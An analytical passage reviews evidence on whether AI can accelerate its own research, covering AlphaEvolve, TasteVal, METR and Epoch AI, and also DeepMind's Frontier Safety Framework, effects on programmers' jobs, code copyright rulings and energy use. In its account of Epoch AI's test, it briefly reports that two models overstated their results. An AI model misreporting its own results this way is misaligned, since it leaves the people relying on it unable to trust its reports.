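Google DeepMind has provided some of the best evidence for the first three premises. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent in which Gemini models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The agent made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, an AI system was helping to train its own successors. The agent also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

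Such gains in training speed can also run out. If a 23% speed-up of one operation saves 1% overall, that operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, and making it instantaneous would have saved about 5%. To keep speeding up training at this rate, AlphaEvolve would have to find similar savings in many other places, and engineers tend to start with the largest.

More recent results suggest that models can also help decide what to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design and interpret experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. By their measure, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This matters for the fourth premise because experiments use a great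 deal of computing power, and choosing them well reduces the number needed. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a trend across successive models does not show that each model caused the next one's improvement.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI's records of how well its models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. An *r* above 1 might explain this, but so might a burst of human ideas, better data or more spending, and the error figures alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

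The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from a test of whether models can come up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. A model can be good at choosing among experiments and still fail to think of the most important one, so these results are compatible with those of *TasteVal*.

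Computing power could limit self-improving systems more than ideas do. Better code does not by itself build chip factories or power stations, and AlphaCode's results show how much computation progress can require without new methods. A one-billion-parameter version solved 12.2% of validation problems with a thousand samples per problem. Each tenfold increase in samples added only four to six percentage points, bringing the figure to 28.4% with a million.

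The same experiments also show how much computation better methods can save. The model needed a million samples to solve 19.6% of problems without the team's improvements to training and selection, but only ten thousand to solve 18.0% with them. If AI could keep finding improvements like these, a shortage of chips would matter less. But the team had to fine-tune at least three models for each setting to measure the improvements reliably, so the search for more efficient methods itself took a lot of computation.

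The first three premises are far better supported than they were in 2022, when AlphaCode could do none of this work. The fourth remains open. *TasteVal* and METR's analysis both describe rapid change over about a year, which is too short to show that gains will keep growing.

### Google DeepMind's later safety framework

DeepMind has since explained its position more fully in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, which sets out levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The September 2025 version has two levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

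The framework recommends strong protection against model theft at the lower level and stronger protection at the higher one. Google DeepMind also said it would review the safety case, a detailed argument that the risks are manageable, before public release or large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. The internal review is important because a system could speed up AI research without ever leaving the company. Keeping AlphaCode private limited misuse by outsiders but would not have reduced this danger.

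Neither level depends on the fourth premise. A model could reach the lower level by speeding up research once, even if later gains shrank. The company would have trouble knowing when that had happened, because it would have to separate the model's contribution from those of its researchers and its additional computing power.

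## Programmers' jobs, ownership of code and energy use

Code generation models may also take work from programmers, use people's code without credit and consume a lot of electricity. These harms can occur even if nobody misuses the models and the models never improve themselves.

Under "Automation", Li and colleagues write that these models could increase the supply of programmers and reduce the demand for them. They suggest this is less worrying because writing code is only part of a programmer's job, and because earlier tools such as compilers, which translate programs into a processor's instructions, moved programmers to higher-level work and opened the field to more people. But opening the field to more people also increases the supply of programmers, which they list as a risk, and it could hold down pay even if the number of jobs grows.

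### How demand for software affects jobs

When programmers become more productive, a company needs fewer of them to produce the same software. But software also becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it if the price falls. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that productivity rises by a factor *A*, the price falls by the same factor, and the elasticity is a constant *ε*. Customers then buy *A*^*ε* times as much software, and each programmer produces *A* times as much, so:

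labour needed = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

The table shows the results if productivity doubles and the price halves.

| Elasticity of demand | Software produced, compared with before | Labour needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% |

The same tool could therefore remove more than a quarter of the work or add two fifths to it. The impact section does not discuss how demand would respond, although the effect on jobs depends on it. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, think demand is more likely to respond strongly in the long run, because businesses need time to develop products that use cheap code. The number of jobs could then fall at first and recover later.

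### Writing code is only part of the job

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) offer the same reassurance more cautiously in the Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They write that the effect on costs may be limited because engineers also spend time on tasks such as conferring with colleagues and writing specifications. But unlike Li and colleagues, who put no time limit on their claim, they tie it to what Codex could do at the time, expect larger effects as models improve, and call for more research.

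*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, supports the basic point. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent together raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. Developers chose whether to use AI, so the figures are less certain than those from a randomised trial.

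If releases are a fair measure of output, productivity rose by a factor of 1.3. By the formula, labour then falls to 88% of its former level at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 114% at 1.5. Both changes are much smaller than if productivity had doubled.

The same study found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. This could mean that people do not want much more software. This is weak evidence, though, because many consumer apps are already free, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

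He and colleagues, whose code review findings appear earlier, measured larger gains at a single company. Its chief technology officer wanted to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company came close to that target in the tenth month. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing as developers used the tools more, doubling only after roughly nine months of use. Output barely rose in older parts of the code.

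He and colleagues consider these results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Pull requests also come earlier in production than releases, and Demirer and colleagues found much smaller gains in releases. Neither study measured whether companies hired fewer programmers as a result.

### Whether people keep the higher-level work

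The comparison with compilers assumes that people will keep the higher-level work. A compiler translates a program that a person has already designed, whereas a coding agent can start from a short request, choose a design, write the code and test it. If agents also become good at deciding what to build and checking the result, programmers may have no higher-level work to move to.

By the end of He and colleagues' study of one company, about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written. AI had also taken on much of the reviewing, which programmers might have expected to do as AI wrote more of the code. Human reviewers were still busier than before, so the company still needed programmers.

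The claim that new tools open up the field is also uncertain. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 GitHub developers. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. He et al., however, found similar gains at every level of seniority. Their data run to 2026 and include much more capable agents, which may explain the difference. But the data cover people a company had already hired, so they leave out beginners who can't get a first job.

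### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on first jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

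The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, so it is not an estimate for software developers. The gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations, which suggests that its cause extends well beyond programming.

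In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the decline to interest rates. Job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, about when the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in the original data had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganised their work around AI so quickly. Google may prefer this explanation because it sells AI products, but anyone can check the dates its economists use.

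They also argue that the age groups are misleading. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and companies hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay about the same size because younger workers move into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a change that affects only the young. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell at about the same rate.

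Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, growing from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and that it remains when they account for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. This makes interest rates a better explanation for 2022 and 2023 than for the past year. The argument about age groups is harder to answer, because a lasting slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, would shrink the youngest group first.

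Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revised results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Crane and Soto studied workers of all ages in jobs that involve a lot of programming. They estimate that annual employment growth in these jobs was about 3 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than before, even allowing for slowdowns in the industries where programmers work. Employment was still growing, so the fall in demand that Li and colleagues thought possible had not reduced the total number of jobs. But Li and colleagues treat programmers as one group, and the payroll data suggest that people looking for their first job may be the most vulnerable.

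### Permission and credit for training code

Developers have to copy code to train a model on it. In the United States, they can do this without permission if a court considers it fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the developer used, and the effect on the market for the original. Li and colleagues say that whether this copying is fair use is an open question for some systems but less relevant to AlphaCode, because they filtered its training data by licence.

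A permissive licence allows almost any use of the code, but it usually requires anyone who redistributes the code to keep the author's copyright notice. A model trained on thousands of files can write a new program without naming any of their authors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide how to give credit, but they do not suggest a way.

The paper's statement about licences is also hard to check. Its description of the "selected" GitHub data lists filters for file size, line length and duplicates, but none for licences. The team may have applied the licence filter when it selected the repositories, but readers cannot tell which licences it accepted. Filtering GitHub code by licence would not establish what rights the team had to the contest solutions it collected from Codeforces. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks the creator of an older dataset for permission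 to use it, but does not mention permission from the contestants.

### What the copying test measured

The AlphaCode team tested whether the system solved problems by copying code from its training data. For 16 validation problems, the team compared correct C++ and Python solutions by AlphaCode and by humans, finding the longest stretch of text each shared with the training data, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Less than 1% of AlphaCode's solutions shared more than 600 characters with the contest data, compared with about 3% of human solutions. On average, though, AlphaCode's longest match was slightly longer than a human's.

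Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. One such block, 805 characters long, appeared in 1.66% of all human Python solutions. The researchers also broke 50 of AlphaCode's solutions into pieces that matched the training data and found no sign that it had copied the main logic of earlier programs.

This is good evidence that AlphaCode was solving new problems, which is what the team wanted to find out, but it does not settle the legal question. A search for identical text misses code with renamed variables, and a court can find infringement without an exact match. The comparison with people also proves little, because a contestant may be reusing their own template. Even if a model never repeats a line, its developers still copied the training data. The test also covered only short contest programs, so another model might copy more when a user asks for a well-known function.

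### The law since 2022

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge made an exception for pirated books that the company had kept in a permanent library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge said that authors with better evidence of lost sales might win. These rulings do not bind other courts, and one might weigh the market for code differently.

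A lawsuit over GitHub Copilot and Codex deals more directly with credit. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under a US law against removing copyright information, such as an author's name or licence terms, from a work. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that the district court applied this law only to identical copies. The programmers had accepted that Copilot more often produced modified versions of their code than exact copies.

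On 16 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of this claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller (2026). The court agreed that the programmers were entitled to sue because they had plausibly described a substantial risk of harm. But it held that the tools do not remove copyright information from existing works, because they create new works that never contained it. The court did not decide the programmers' second theory, based on the use of their code as training input, because it treated that theory as forfeited. The appeal concerned only part of the case and did not settle whether training on public code is fair use.

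Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a win for internet users and programmers, because it kept a narrow law from becoming a new source of liability. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that people who share their code publicly were less happy. They have some reason to worry, because under the court's reasoning a model that rewrites what it has learned is safer from this kind of claim than one that repeats it word for word, even though it gives the original programmers no more credit. AlphaCode's low rate of copying would therefore have helped DeepMind in such a case, but not the people whose code the model learned from.

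### How much computing AlphaCode used

According to the impact section, training AlphaCode and sampling programs from it each took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days. A petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations, so even a hundred petaFLOPS-days is nearly 10²².

A petaFLOPS-day measures computation, not electricity use, which depends on how efficient the chips and cooling are. For example, a hypothetical system that draws three kilowatts at one petaFLOPS would use 72 kilowatt-hours a day. At that rate, 300 petaFLOPS-days would take about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly what two American homes use in a year. That is small for an industrial project, but it covers only one of the two stages, and the team trained many other models during its experiments. Google's renewable energy purchases may reduce the resulting emissions, but not the electricity the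 work requires.

### When a finished program saves energy

Li and colleagues point out that almost any computer can run a finished program cheaply, while a neural network usually needs specialised chips. Suppose that creating a program takes energy *G*, each run of it takes *c*, and having a model do the same task directly takes *m*. The program saves energy overall once the number of runs exceeds:

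*G* / (*m* − *c*)

If running a generated program uses almost no energy, and each sample uses about as much as having the model do the task once, the program breaks even after as many runs as there were samples. AlphaCode generated up to a million samples per problem, so a program would have to run about a million times to make up for the energy used to generate them. A program on a busy website could run that often in a day, but a contest program runs on perhaps a few hundred tests and is then no longer needed.

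Coding agents can use less energy if they reach a working program in fewer attempts. An agent that calls a model 500 times to write a program would break even on energy after about 500 runs of that program, if each run replaced a model call of similar size. But few people would use a neural network for ordinary software tasks such as calculating a payroll. The realistic alternative is a program written by a person, which takes just as little energy to run, so the energy spent on generating the program is extra and has to be weighed against the programmer's time.

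The argument fails for agents that call a model continuously. An agent that answers customers' messages, for example, may need the model for every reply and never produces a finished program that could run in the model's place. Willison quotes a June 2025 figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of about 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, equivalent to 5 to 10 seconds of streaming video. At that rate, an agent making a thousand calls a day would use about 124 kilowatt-hours a year. A coding agent could use much more per call because it often has to read long files. The figure also leaves out the energy used to train the model and build data centres. An agent can still save energy by writing a small program for the routine part of its work and calling the model only for the rest.

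Easier code generation could also lead people to create programs that hardly anyone runs. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. Even if such an app runs efficiently, it may never save as much energy as was used to write it.
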